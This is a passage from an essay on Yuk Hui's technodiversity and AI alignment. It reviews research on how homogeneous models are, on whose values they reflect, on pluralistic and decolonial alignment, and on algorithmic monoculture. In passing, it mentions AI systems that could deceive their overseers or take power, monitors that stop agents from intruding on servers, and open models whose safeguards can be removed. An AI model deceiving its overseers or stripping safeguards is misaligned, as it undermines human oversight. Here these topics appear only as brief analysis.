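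*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a technical reason to doubt that the procedure is neutral. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, describes a "simple thesis" that engineers can first solve the technical problem of alignment and then load whatever values they like. He observes that a reinforcement learning agent learns by maximising its total reward over time. This suits utilitarians, for whom the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. It is a much worse fit for people who believe in rights, since a right forbids certain ways of treating a person even when they would raise the total. Gabriel is cautious about this, and a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests outright. But if he is right, the method these companies share already favours some values over others, and Hui's premise is more than an observation that companies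 copy one another.

### Do the models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, drawn from real users' requests to a chatbot, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 was almost as close to OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to a model by its Chinese competitor Alibaba (0.82), and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some identical phrases when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues don't establish a cause, but they suggest that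 companies may share sources of data, or that models may have learned from text that other models wrote.

The reward step may contribute. In the ratings collected, 25 people rated each answer or pair of answers, and reward models predicted the average rating less well where people disagreed. Developers who train on these models' scores lose information about disagreement where it is greatest.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think that the similarity figures exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone even if their ideas differ. For example, one metaphor for time might compare it to a river and another to a thief. Pairs like this typically score about 0.7, and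 between 20 and 32 per cent of them pass the 0.8 mark, compared with 61 per cent in the original result, which came from a setting meant to increase variety. Some sameness therefore remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors about time, written by 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, used a river. So did 90.2 per cent of the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open-weight models. The remaining answers used many different images. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of the spread of answers more than tripled. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could be due to chance.

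Nobody knows how many people would have chosen a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them and dropped the comparison. The river is one of the oldest images of time, and it isn't especially Western. Heraclitus famously used it, and in the *Analects* Confucius stands beside a stream and remarks that everything passes on like this, day and night. A model that always writes about the river is less useful to a poet, but it hasn't necessarily imposed one culture's image on another.

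*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) includes the human comparison missing here, though for a different task. The researchers asked models and people to state the moral of stories in several languages. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 came closer to the average person's answer than people came to one another's. This is a modest achievement, since an answer in the middle of a group is close to everyone's. All the models also varied less from language to language than people did. They mentioned widely approved values such as security and benevolence too often, and power and pleasure too rarely. This is better evidence of flattening than the similarity scores, though it comes from a single, rather school-like task.

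### Whose values do the models reflect?

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two surveys that thousands of people in both countries had already answered. One asks how well 36 statements on topics such as loyalty and equality describe the respondent. The other asks how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce and euthanasia. On both surveys, the models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second survey, the Chinese models leaned towards the American answers only about a tenth less than the American models did. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, brought its answers only a little closer to those of Chinese people.

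Taken at face value, this strongly supports the idea of a single logic that leans American. But on the survey of 36 statements, the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so that survey isn't a good guide to what would count as answering like a Chinese person. The second survey doesn't have this problem, and the American lean is clear there too.

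Political questionnaires give similar results. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, the independent researcher Barmettler (2026) put 67 questions from a Swiss voting guide to 66 models from five countries. All the models fell in a narrow region left of the centre of the Swiss parliament, and their country of origin made no measurable difference. The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3 per cent) than members of a single Swiss party did (88.6 per cent). But when Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda and asked for a yes or a no, their answers diverged. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision 97.9 per cent of the time and xAI's Grok only 60.4 per cent, because Grok answered no to all but three proposals, whichever side had made them. Most of the votes were old enough for the results to have been in the training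 data, so the high scores may partly reflect memory. Still, the models' questionnaire answers didn't predict their referendum answers, and most evidence that models share one set of values comes from questionnaires.

Some tests are also too easy to reveal differences in values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models, including Chinese ones, made almost identical choices across 3,000 dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. The researchers conclude that alignment produces the same pattern in every culture. But the 47 people they tested also matched the models with a correlation of 0.99, which suggests the dilemmas have obvious answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares leading models with the full range of human value profiles and places most of them near one edge, where the most socially approved values are. This agrees with the study of story morals and suggests that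 preference training favours whatever sounds good to most raters, wherever they live.

Other researchers have found differences between countries' models. According to *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), assessments of well-known political figures varied between models from different regions, and also when the same model was used in different languages. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that, when questioned in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen gave answers close to Chinese values, such as a greater acceptance of hierarchy, whereas DeepSeek's answers on hierarchy resembled those of American models. On one measure in *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, European models had the highest median score for freedom (0.83) and Chinese models the lowest (0.67). Another measure gave high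 scores for most values, and the researchers call for further proof.

Influence also runs from China to America. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers writing in *Nature* found more than three million Chinese-language documents in a widely used open training set and studied how material from state-coordinated media gets into models. Some GPT and Claude models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates between 3 and nearly 10 per cent. So American and Chinese models have partly overlapping sources and similar training, but their developers' governments make different demands on them. The models differ most clearly where a state or company has decided they should, as on politically sensitive questions in China.

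### Alignment has competing aims

None of this shows that developers agree on what alignment is for. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find three ideals of alignment. An AI system may count as aligned if it reliably does the task its developers intend, if its use doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, or if it doesn't pursue goals of its own that could lead it to take power from people. These aims can conflict. Making a model invent fewer facts serves the first two, but someone who fears an AI takeover may object that it also makes the system more competent, and so possibly better at deceiving its overseers.

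The three ideals also imply different attitudes to sameness. People who work on safety want a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the language or wording of the request. But Jha and colleagues count homogenisation among the social harms that some people call misalignment, so someone who wants aligned AI in that sense would object to the river metaphors for the same reason as a defender of technodiversity.

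Gabriel also starts from moral disagreement. He thinks theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to discover the one true morality and encode it. He suggested three ways to find such principles. People could look for what their traditions already agree on, such as human rights. They could ask which rules they would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Or they could combine everyone's views by a method such as voting. Hui objects that alignment fails because norms differ, but Gabriel had already given up the assumption that everyone shares the same norms.

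In 2023 Gabriel and colleagues at DeepMind tested the veil of ignorance on about 2,500 people. Participants played a harvesting game in which an AI helper could either raise the whole group's yield or help whoever had the worst field. Those who chose the helper's rule before they knew which field they would get were more likely to favour the worst off. In 2025 Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, a colleague at Google, argued that neither the user's intentions nor the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless" is enough for alignment, because developers owe a justification to everyone a system affects. They proposed using fair processes to choose the principles for alignment. Other researchers have since developed pluralistic and decolonial versions of alignment, which try to build disagreement into the system.

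People seem to agree at least on many of the words used in AI ethics. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) reads more than a hundred sets of AI principles from governments, companies and institutions around the world and finds the same themes in them, including fairness, transparency and privacy, though the reading is interpretive and gives no counts. Younas notes that fairness may mean equal rights in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third, and attributes the convergence to exchange between cultures. This is a useful alternative to the idea that any similarity must come from one dominant culture, although companies also have an obvious reason to use words that offend nobody.

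Gabriel's approach weakens the claim that alignment imposes one set of values, but it keeps the same basic relation between people and machines. However fair the procedure, people still agree on principles and then put them into the machine. The procedures also have a history. The veil of ignorance comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, and a Confucian might reply that people who don't know whose child or parent they are lack the knowledge they need to work out what they owe others.

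### Protection, profit and mastery

Critics of AI control often mean different things by control. Developers whose monitoring program stops an AI agent from breaking into a stranger's server are protecting people who never chose to use the system. When a company tunes a chatbot so that customers keep talking to it and renew their subscriptions, it is controlling the system for profit. Mastery is an attitude that can accompany either kind of control. Someone who has it sees an AI system, and perhaps everything else, only as a more or less successful means to given ends. A person can have this attitude without controlling anything.

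The Chinese rules combine controls with different purposes in one document. Providers must protect personal information, keep children from becoming dependent on their services, and suppress content that harms the nation's image. The first two requirements protect individuals, while the third protects the government's authority. Like control for profit, the third serves the controller's own advantage, even if no money is involved.

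Enframing fits mastery best, because Heidegger meant by it a way in which things appear to people, whatever people then do with them. It only partly fits control for profit. A company may well come to see its models, their training text and its users' attention as reserves. But merchants wanted profit long before the seventeenth-century physics in which Heidegger saw the first signs of enframing, and a state can treat everything as a resource without wanting to sell any of it.

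Control that protects third parties is the hardest kind to describe as enframing, though Heidegger might not have accepted this exception. His 1953 lecture names regulating and securing as the chief characteristics of how modern technology reveals things, which suggests that safety measures are part of the system they guard. This is true of some measures, such as when engineers inspect a dam to keep the current flowing, or a company filters its chatbot's insults to keep its advertisers. It is much less plausible for a rule that makes the dam release water for a village downstream, even though the dam then generates less electricity, or for a developer's decision to withhold a profitable model because it could help someone make a weapon. Both of these measures protect people for reasons other than their usefulness.

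Even so, nobody can tell a developer's attitude from the measure it takes. Like Kant's shopkeeper, a developer may withhold the model because doing so is right or because a disaster would be bad for business, and the published training methods look the same in both cases. Better evidence would come from cases where protecting strangers costs a developer money and earns it no public credit.

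## How could AI systems be built on different values and designs?

Hui names no existing AI system that would count as technodiverse, so candidates come mainly from other people's proposals. Some researchers want a single model to represent many people's values. Others want communities to adapt or train their own models. A few start with the design, asking what idea of its users a system is built on and what the system is for.

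Hui's remarks on gardens suggest how to tell real technodiversity from variety on one platform. In *Placing Technology*, an interview for an architecture journal, Perera and Koh (2024) asked him what cosmotechnics means for building. He answered that Chinese, Japanese and European gardens all express relations between people and their surroundings, but give those relations different weights. He contrasted this with what the architect Rem Koolhaas called the generic city, in which every place comes to look like an airport. By this standard, AI systems would have to differ in how they relate people to one another and to the world, and differences in the opinions they express would not be enough.

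### One model for many values

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) gave the first systematic account of a model that reflects many values, and described three versions. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's people approve of euthanasia and 40 per cent don't. An Overton-pluralistic model (named after the "Overton window", the range of publicly acceptable opinions) sets out both positions with their reasons. A steerably pluralistic model answers as a Catholic or a utilitarian would, if the user asks it to. A distributionally pluralistic model approves in about 60 per cent of its answers when many people ask the same question. That would help a researcher simulate a survey, but it wouldn't help a patient who asks once and sees only one side.

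Preference training works against the distributional version because it can turn a 60 per cent majority view into an answer the model gives almost every time. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment on survey questions that people had also answered, and the aligned models' answers were usually further from the human distribution.

The Overton version doesn't yet work well either. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,200 Americans to judge eight models' answers to 60 questions. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it felt the answer represented them. On average, the models covered 35 to 41 per cent of the viewpoints. This is a demanding test, because an answer can describe a position accurately and still leave those who hold it dissatisfied.

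Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, traced part of the cause to how developers collect preferences. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. A rater choosing between two nearly identical answers can't show that she wanted something else, so hiring raters from more countries doesn't help by itself. Alignment methods learned the differences between people much better when the researchers prompted a model to write deliberately different answers for people to choose from.

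These repairs would help a voter who wants to understand both sides of a referendum. But a company that completed them would own a single model able to represent everyone's views. Hui wants technodiversity to limit any all-encompassing system, and the repairs would make this one more encompassing. A Catholic and a utilitarian would each recognise their own convictions in its answers, but both would be using the same firm's product with different settings.

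### Different models for different communities

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, wants to take the choice of values away from the model's owner. Varshney argues in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024) that alignment repeats the colonial practice of altering the moral beliefs of the people being ruled. Companies that offer closed models decide what is right and wrong for everyone who builds on them, and they treat their principles as universal. They also accept only values that can be written as explicit instructions, although many societies have taught morality through stories, sculpture or dance.

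Varshney takes his alternative from Hindu thought, which he values because it has no single founder or book and has always included argument about *dharma*, or right conduct. Hindu thinkers distinguish *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, duties everyone shares, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, duties that depend on a person's position and circumstances. A soldier who believes in not harming others may still kill in battle, and a doctor who believes in telling the truth may still lie to spare a patient a shock. A model aligned in this way would have different duties in a clinic and in a court.

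The doctor example also shows a difficulty with the idea, which is that someone still has to decide what the context requires. Many patients today would object to the lie, but a medical association could defend it by appealing to the doctor's special duty.

Varshney's proposed system has four main parts:

- An open base model, whose parameters anyone can download.
- Small add-ons, each of which adapts the model to the values of one community. Engineers derive them from rules, and if possible also from stories and art.
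- A public library in which people can use, revise and combine the add-ons.
- A controller that picks one or more add-ons for each request, using a description of the social situation.

The add-ons rely on a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Engineers leave a large table of the model's parameters, W, unchanged and train two thin tables, A and B, whose product they add to W, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. If A and B have a width of 8, they have 65,536 entries between them, or one for every 256 in W.

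Varshney uses a story from the *Mahābhārata* to explain why the low cost matters. Ekalavya, a boy from a forest tribe, wants to learn archery, but the royal teacher Droṇa refuses to teach him. Ekalavya practises in front of a statue of Droṇa and becomes the best archer in the world. Droṇa then demands the boy's right thumb as his fee, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Varshney compares this with open models that communities may use in principle but can't afford to adapt.

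An add-on can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but the community still inherits the training text, the architecture and the aim of predicting the next word from whoever trained the base model. For the controller, Varshney suggests a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries several options, records how well each one scored in which circumstances, and increasingly chooses those that scored well. When he wrote, researchers had used one in work on alignment, but not with language models. A further problem is that a bandit needs a score, whereas the soldier and the doctor are supposed to do their duty because it is theirs. Varshney considers whether *karma*, which rewards people for following their *dharma*, could help with evaluation, but he finds that the tradition doesn't usually explain how karma is calculated.

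*ArGen* (Madan, 2025), which describes a medical assistant trained on principles from the *Bhagavad Gita*, gives some idea of what happens to a concept when it is turned into a training score. Another model scores each answer, programmed rules add penalties, and training reinforces the better answers with GRPO, a method DeepSeek published. By Madan's own measurement, the assistant kept to its field 70.9 per cent better than the model he started from. In his code, *dharma* is a function that checks whether an answer stays within the medical field. The *Gita* does teach that doing one's own duty badly is better than doing another's well, so the translation has some basis. But a bank that didn't want its chatbot to discuss politics could use the same function under another name. Madan intends the framework to work with any set of principles, which is good engineering but makes *ArGen* poor evidence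 for a different technics.

Most community models also adapt something made elsewhere. Varshney's example is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health built for its work in East Africa. Its engineers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens (pieces of words) of Swahili, then taught it to answer questions about topics such as health and farming. Meta had trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, some six thousand times as many. UlizaLlama is still a significant achievement even if it doesn't meet Hui's standard for technodiversity, because for a pregnant woman with a question, getting an answer in her own language may matter far more than where the model came from.

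In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, invited people to read Māori phrases aloud and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. Its engineers used the recordings to train a speech recogniser with Mozilla's open-source software, which was a standard method. The terms of use were less standard. Following the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and it allows others to use them only in ways that benefit Māori. An idea about what people owe to their ancestors' language thus determined who may use the recordings and what they may build. This brings the project closer to Hui's definition of cosmotechnics than Madan's medical assistant, even though its software is less unusual.

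ICI Berlin points out that such counter-colonial projects are limited because computing power is concentrated and training data is unequally supplied. They also face a political difficulty, since somebody has to speak for the community. Varshney knows that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify violence against Muslims, and that critics want to avoid Hindu moral philosophy because of caste. He replies that caste can be separated from the tradition and that debate has always been part of it. That answers the charge against the tradition, but a library of add-ons has no procedure for a Dalit, a member of a group below the caste hierarchy, to contest the add-on her village's leaders chose.

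Varshney's answer on safety is weaker. Open models also let people remove safeguards, such as those against helping someone build a weapon. He calls such worries paternalistic and cites an argument that open models add negligible risk. But that argument was about the models of 2023, so it can't settle the question for more capable ones. It also isn't paternalistic to protect people who ask for protection from weapons that others might build.

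### A network without profiles

The clearest example of a different design in Hui's own work comes from social media. Around 2012 he was a researcher at the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI) in Paris, which his teacher Stiegler directed. Facebook was still growing fast, and Stiegler wanted to do more than criticize it. Hui and Harry Halpin, a computer scientist who also worked for the W3C, set out the theory for an alternative in *Collective Individuation* (2012).

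Hui and Halpin begin with the psychologist Jacob Moreno, who studied a girls' school in Hudson, New York, where runaways were 14 times as common as normal. Moreno mapped the relationships among the girls and used the map to reallocate them, after which fewer ran away. Hui and Halpin conclude that a diagram of social relations can also change those relations. But such diagrams treat each person as a dot that exists before the lines connecting it to others. Facebook works the same way, since each user first has a profile and groups form when profiles connect. Simondon had argued that people become individuals partly through the groups they belong to, a process he called individuation. Hui and Halpin wanted software based on this idea.

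In Hui and Halpin's design, users must belong to a project to make full use of the network. Members set the project's goal, divide up the tasks and follow their progress. Project groups can merge, split and look for one another. A group can let its members stay anonymous, and its shared keys encrypt its data so that even the people running the servers can't read it. Hui and Halpin modelled the design on a map that volunteers made from text messages on the Ushahidi platform to help rescuers find people after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. They called the design's requirements sketches that still needed to be implemented.

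IRI's project page, *SocialWeb*, lists Hui as the researcher, the engineer Julia Anaya as responsible for the implementation, and Halpin and Alexandre Monnin as coordinators. The international office of the US Navy's research agency funded the project, even though the network was meant to free people from control. Halpin and Lovink (2022) say in *Another Social Network is Possible!* that Halpin led the design of the prototype, with help from interns. The prototype built on Crabgrass, group software by the anarchist collective Riseup, in which small invited groups share one timeline, wikis and files. Crabgrass kept all its groups on one server, so the developers added XMPP, an open messaging standard that let groups on different servers work together.

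The prototype attracted interest and further funding, but it didn't become a network people used. Halpin and Lovink explain that Stiegler couldn't keep paying the programmers needed to compete with Silicon Valley's easy-to-use software. Halpin also worked on open standards for social networks at the W3C and later left the organisation, which he thought had fallen under the influence of the big platforms. Parts of those standards now underlie the Fediverse, a loose federation of independent social networks.

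Another line of work led to Message Layer Security, a protocol for encrypting group conversations. Halpin and Lovink trace it to a European project that Halpin and Stiegler set up together, and they stress that its basic unit is the group. This is their own account, and engineers from companies including Cisco and Facebook's parent also helped write the protocol. Any protocol for encrypting group chats has to handle groups, so this feature need not reflect Simondon's ideas. Halpin and Lovink also report that Google and Facebook planned to adopt the protocol, so the part of the idea that spread furthest was one that fitted into the companies' existing products.

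The design itself still passes the test because it changes what a user is and what the network is for, rather than only putting other values into Facebook. Its philosophy came from Paris, however, so technodiversity needn't come from a non-European cosmology. Little in the design corresponds to a cosmic order, and Hui had not yet introduced the word cosmotechnics.

The alternative may also fail to escape enframing. A network that assigns tasks and monitors progress resembles office project-management software, and it has no place for people who only want to chat with a friend, which they can do on Facebook without a goal. Hui and Halpin would presumably answer that members set the goals themselves. That is a real difference from an office, but nothing in the software ensures it.

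Hui and Halpin didn't apply their idea to AI, but it could be extended to it fairly easily. Developers also design most chatbots around a single user with an account and a private conversation, and train them on the preferences of individual raters. A group-based system might instead belong to a class or a farming cooperative. Its members would decide together what it remembers and judge it by whether they had become better at working things out among themselves. Engineers could build this on an ordinary language model, so a different design doesn't always need different mathematics.

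### Personal embeddings

Karin Valis instead explores what an individual can do to a finished model. SHWEP, a podcast on the history of Western esotericism, introduces her as a machine learning engineer in Berlin who combines technology with the occult. In one project, she looked for the main figures of the tarot inside an image model. She also made Cellulare, a tool for exploring unusual states of mind, for a European foundation for shamanic studies. She spoke about "Animating Personal Embeddings" at the Berlin symposium on Hui's work.

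An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a word or an image a position in a space where similar things lie close together. In *Proto-Synthetic Symbols*, Valis observes that an individual can't retrain a whole model but can cheaply add something to this space. She mentions Dreambooth, the method behind apps that make an avatar from half a dozen photographs of someone's face. It ties a new name to the person in the photographs, and the model can then draw that person in any setting. Valis calls the insertion shallow. In principle, someone could insert a family altar or a local spirit in the same way.

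Whether this helps other cosmologies depends on the rest of the space, because the new object gets its meaning from its neighbours, which come from the training data. If the model places a mountain spirit near characters from fantasy games, a handful of photographs won't teach it what the spirit's worshippers owe to the mountain. Palinode's *Platonic Embeddings Jam*, a discussion of embeddings and old cosmologies, brings up the contested hypothesis that large models converge on similar internal spaces whatever their language or medium. If the hypothesis is right, it is a bigger obstacle, because personal additions are local changes to a space that is becoming the same in every large model. The discussion also raises the suspicion that the models only formalise the imprint of human bodies and culture, in which case the convergence would partly reflect what they were all trained on.

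### What diversity might be worth

Separate models cost money and repeat work, so a defender of diversity needs a reason to pay for them. Hui's reason is that technodiversity is linked to biodiversity and to noodiversity, the diversity of thought. In *I don't think we can get a fairer world by collecting more*, an interview with the Basque magazine ARGIA, he gives the example of pesticides. People in different places used to deal with pests in different ways, each involving local knowledge. Once everyone took pesticide to be the solution, they lost the other techniques, then the knowledge behind them, and many species as well. He concludes that it makes no sense to protect birds without asking which technology people use on the land.

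Hui sees no diversity in AI at present, only a general belief that more data will solve the problem. When face recognition fails on black people's faces, he notes, engineers respond by collecting more images of black people. He doubts that this leads to a fairer world. More data may lower the error rate, but it doesn't address the objection that police shouldn't scan faces at all.

The comparison with nature can mislead, because people don't need diversity in everything. Pilots, for example, are better off if all airports use the same signals. Agriculture is a more exact comparison. In 1970 a new strain of fungus destroyed roughly 15 per cent of the American maize harvest. Farmers could buy seed from many companies, but this didn't protect them, because about 85 per cent of the crop shared a type of cytoplasm (the material around the cell's nucleus) that made the plants vulnerable to the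 fungus. Seed growers used it because it saved them the work of removing the plants' tassels.

Computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that hire from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms share. If both use the algorithm and it wrongly ranks a good candidate low, the firm that chooses second repeats the mistake, whereas a separate evaluator might have noticed the candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that there are cases in which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together would hire better people if neither used it. This loss occurs even when everything works as intended.

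Applicants have a different reason to care. As a made-up example, suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to the same three firms.

| How the three firms screen | Chance that a firm wrongly rejects a qualified person | Wrong rejections | People rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate human evaluators | 20% | 6,000 | 80 |
| One shared program | 10% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Three adapted versions of one base model | 10%, of which 8 points come from the base | 3,000 | about 800 |
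| Three programs with independent errors | 10% | 3,000 | 10 |

The shared program halves the number of wrong rejections, so each firm has reason to prefer it. But it leaves more than twelve times as many people with no job offer, because it rejects the same people at every firm. With independent evaluators, the chance of three wrong rejections is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Adapting the base model for each firm barely helps if most of the errors come from the base. This is the same problem as with the maize, and it applies to Varshney's add-ons wherever communities share one base model.

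The last row is the best for everyone, but buying from three companies may not achieve it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when their providers and architectures differed. This is a reason to vary what models learn from and how they learn it, not just who makes them, though it doesn't show that a different cosmology would produce that variety. Greater variety can also take more labour. After the 1970 corn blight, seed companies gave up the shared cytoplasm and went back to paying people to pull off the tassels by hand.

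## What would dealing with AI without mastery involve, and would it keep oversight?

New designs take years and money, but a hospital or a developer can also change how it deals with the AI systems it already has. People with an attitude of mastery see a system only as a means to given ends. In the alternative, called non-mastery here, people also accept limits on what they demand of a system and on what they hand over to it. The term isn't Hui's, and he has written no rules of conduct for it. He told Gardels that technology belongs to a reality much larger than itself, and that ignorance of this reality leads to its total domination, but he didn't say what an engineer or a patient should therefore do.

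Other writers, some of them starting from Hui, have gone further by drawing on Daoism, Confucianism, Indigenous thought from North America and the Pacific, and ancient Mexico. None of them wrote for safety engineers, so readers have to do some work to find out what these writers think people owe, what people should refrain from, and who decides.

### Tools that gather dust

Alan Jacobs, an American literary scholar, turned to Hui out of frustration that a critique of technology he considers correct has changed almost nothing. In an essay reprinted in the Ellul Forum (2021), he summarizes the argument shared by critics such as Ivan Illich, Ursula Franklin and Albert Borgmann. They hold that powerful technologies come to dominate the people they should serve, so people ought to choose tools that fit into human life, such as a table that a family gathers around. Jacobs thinks the argument has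 had little effect because few people read such books, and most choose whatever saves them effort without setting them apart from their friends. He hopes that Hui's cosmotechnics can supply the positive picture of a good life that the critics only hint at.

Jacobs finds this picture in the eightieth verse of the *Laozi*, which describes a small state with few people. They have tools that work ten or a hundred times faster, as well as boats, carriages and weapons, but they leave them all unused, without smashing them as the Luddites did. Jacobs connects this with *wu wei*, acting without forcing, which he explains as a choice not to control. The connection is his own, and Hui might not welcome it, since Hui distrusts readers who offer *wu wei* as Eastern wisdom while leaving technology as it is.

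For Jacobs, people owe attention to the "ten thousand things", the Daoist phrase for everything in the world, because they learn from them which tools they need. They don't use a power just because they have it. It is less clear who decides which tools go unused. In Jacobs's account, the villagers aren't interested in them. But the Chinese verb in these lines, *shi*, can mean "cause" as well as "let", so the lines could also describe a ruler who makes sure his people don't use the tools. Another verse says that the sage governs by emptying people's minds and filling their bellies. A visitor might not be able to tell contented villagers from subjects whose ruler has kept them ignorant.

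Jacobs's other example is Ursula Le Guin's novel *Always Coming Home* (1985), about an imaginary people called the Kesh. One of their villages has a terminal connected to a vast AI, the City of Mind. Anyone may use it, but hardly anyone cares to. The Kesh can ignore the City of Mind because it gathers information but doesn't allot their land or decide who sees the healer. A patient can't ignore a program in the same way if it decides when she will see a surgeon.

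*Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism* (Zhu, Mah and Cho, 2026) looks at devices that people do use. The researchers interviewed 18 Daoist priests, scholars and practitioners about how they reflect on their daily lives, to advise designers of technology meant to help people reflect. Such designers usually assume a motivated user who reviews data about herself and then improves. The researchers cite studies in which weight-loss apps made eating disorders worse and the standard goal of 10,000 steps a day distorted how people judged their own data. People also tend to trust the device and doubt their own feelings. The researchers derive three qualities of Daoist reflection from the interviews, which they call stillness, resonance and emergence, and they take *wu wei* to mean receptivity instead of mastery.

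In practice, this would mostly change the pace. Other designers have built Photobox, a wooden chest that now and then prints one of its owner's photographs at a moment she can't choose. Zhu and colleagues mention such "slow technology" with some approval, though they think its makers still treat reflection as a deliberate act of the mind. But while slowness is harmless in a Photobox, someone could die if an ambulance dispatcher were slow.

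Daoism also has a more awkward implication for AI oversight, which consists largely of rules. Jacobs cites the verse in which virtue that comes only from rules is a sure sign that the Way is absent.

### Roles and rites

Confucians are more comfortable with rules, as long as people practise them until they become second nature. In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, the Hong Kong philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argues that a Confucian ethics of technology is incomplete without *li*, a word for rites that also covers manners, such as how to receive a guest. His approach, based on *li*, emphasises community, performance and the aesthetic side of conduct, so how people do a thing matters as well as what they achieve by it.

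Wong has applied this to robots that look after old or sick people. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had warned of moral deskilling, in which nurses and families may lose the skill of caring if robots take over the washing, feeding and conversation through which people learn it. She would design robots that leave people enough opportunities to practise. Wong agrees but thinks the loss goes beyond individuals. Each community has its own customs of care, including what one says to a frail patient and how one behaves at the bedside, and these give care its meaning. He wants designers to start from these customs before they automate anything. He would even let devices nudge people towards good manners, and borrows the example of a mobile phone that shouts back at an owner who talks too loudly in public.

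*Images, Moral Feelings, and Rites* (2025) discusses an old Confucian phrase about embedding the rites in Qi, the character for "tool" that Hui pairs with Dao. A Confucian could therefore treat software somewhat like a ritual vessel, whose correct use keeps people in their proper relations.

The main duty here is to fulfil one's role. A doctor or a daughter does not delegate the acts that make her one, and people in such roles decide together, guided by tradition, which acts those are. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu has derived matching rules for robots. A robot's first duty is to fulfil its assigned role. Unless it has no other option, it must not do to people what they would most dislike. It must also help people improve morally and refuse to help with projects that would bring out the worst in them. Because the role comes first, whoever assigns it has most of the power.

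The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is close to a Confucian rite, and it also serves as oversight. Before the first cut, everyone in the operating theatre gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, the site and the operation. This gives a junior nurse a moment when speaking up is part of her job. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after staff began to use the checklist. A later study in Ontario found no significant fall. One possible reason is that staff can read out a checklist without paying attention, a problem similar to the one Confucius complained about in people who performed rites without reverence.

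Wong admits that rites are conservative and may fail when a technology changes everything at once. He replies that people have revised their rites before and that such a change would upset other moral standards too, but this is only a partial answer.

### Relatives and captives

In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) want to find a place for AI among people's relatives, so that it is treated neither as a mere tool nor as a slave. Many Indigenous peoples count animals, plants, rocks and winds among their relations. Lewis and colleagues were responding to an essay by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and they fault him for still putting human flourishing first. They stress that they speak only for themselves.

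They take their idea of respect from the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria, for whom it involves two attitudes: accepting self-discipline in order to act responsibly towards other forms of life, and seeking covenants with them on terms agreeable to both sides. The Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista gives the example of a Hawaiian story in which the first taro plant grew from the body of a stillborn child, Hāloa, whose younger brother tended the plant and depended on it for food. Hawaiians therefore avoid arguing at a meal when *poi*, a paste made from taro, is on the table, so their relation to a plant limits what they may say to one another. Arista thinks that an AI which serves only to increase its developers' power and wealth upsets the balance among people as well as between people and AI.

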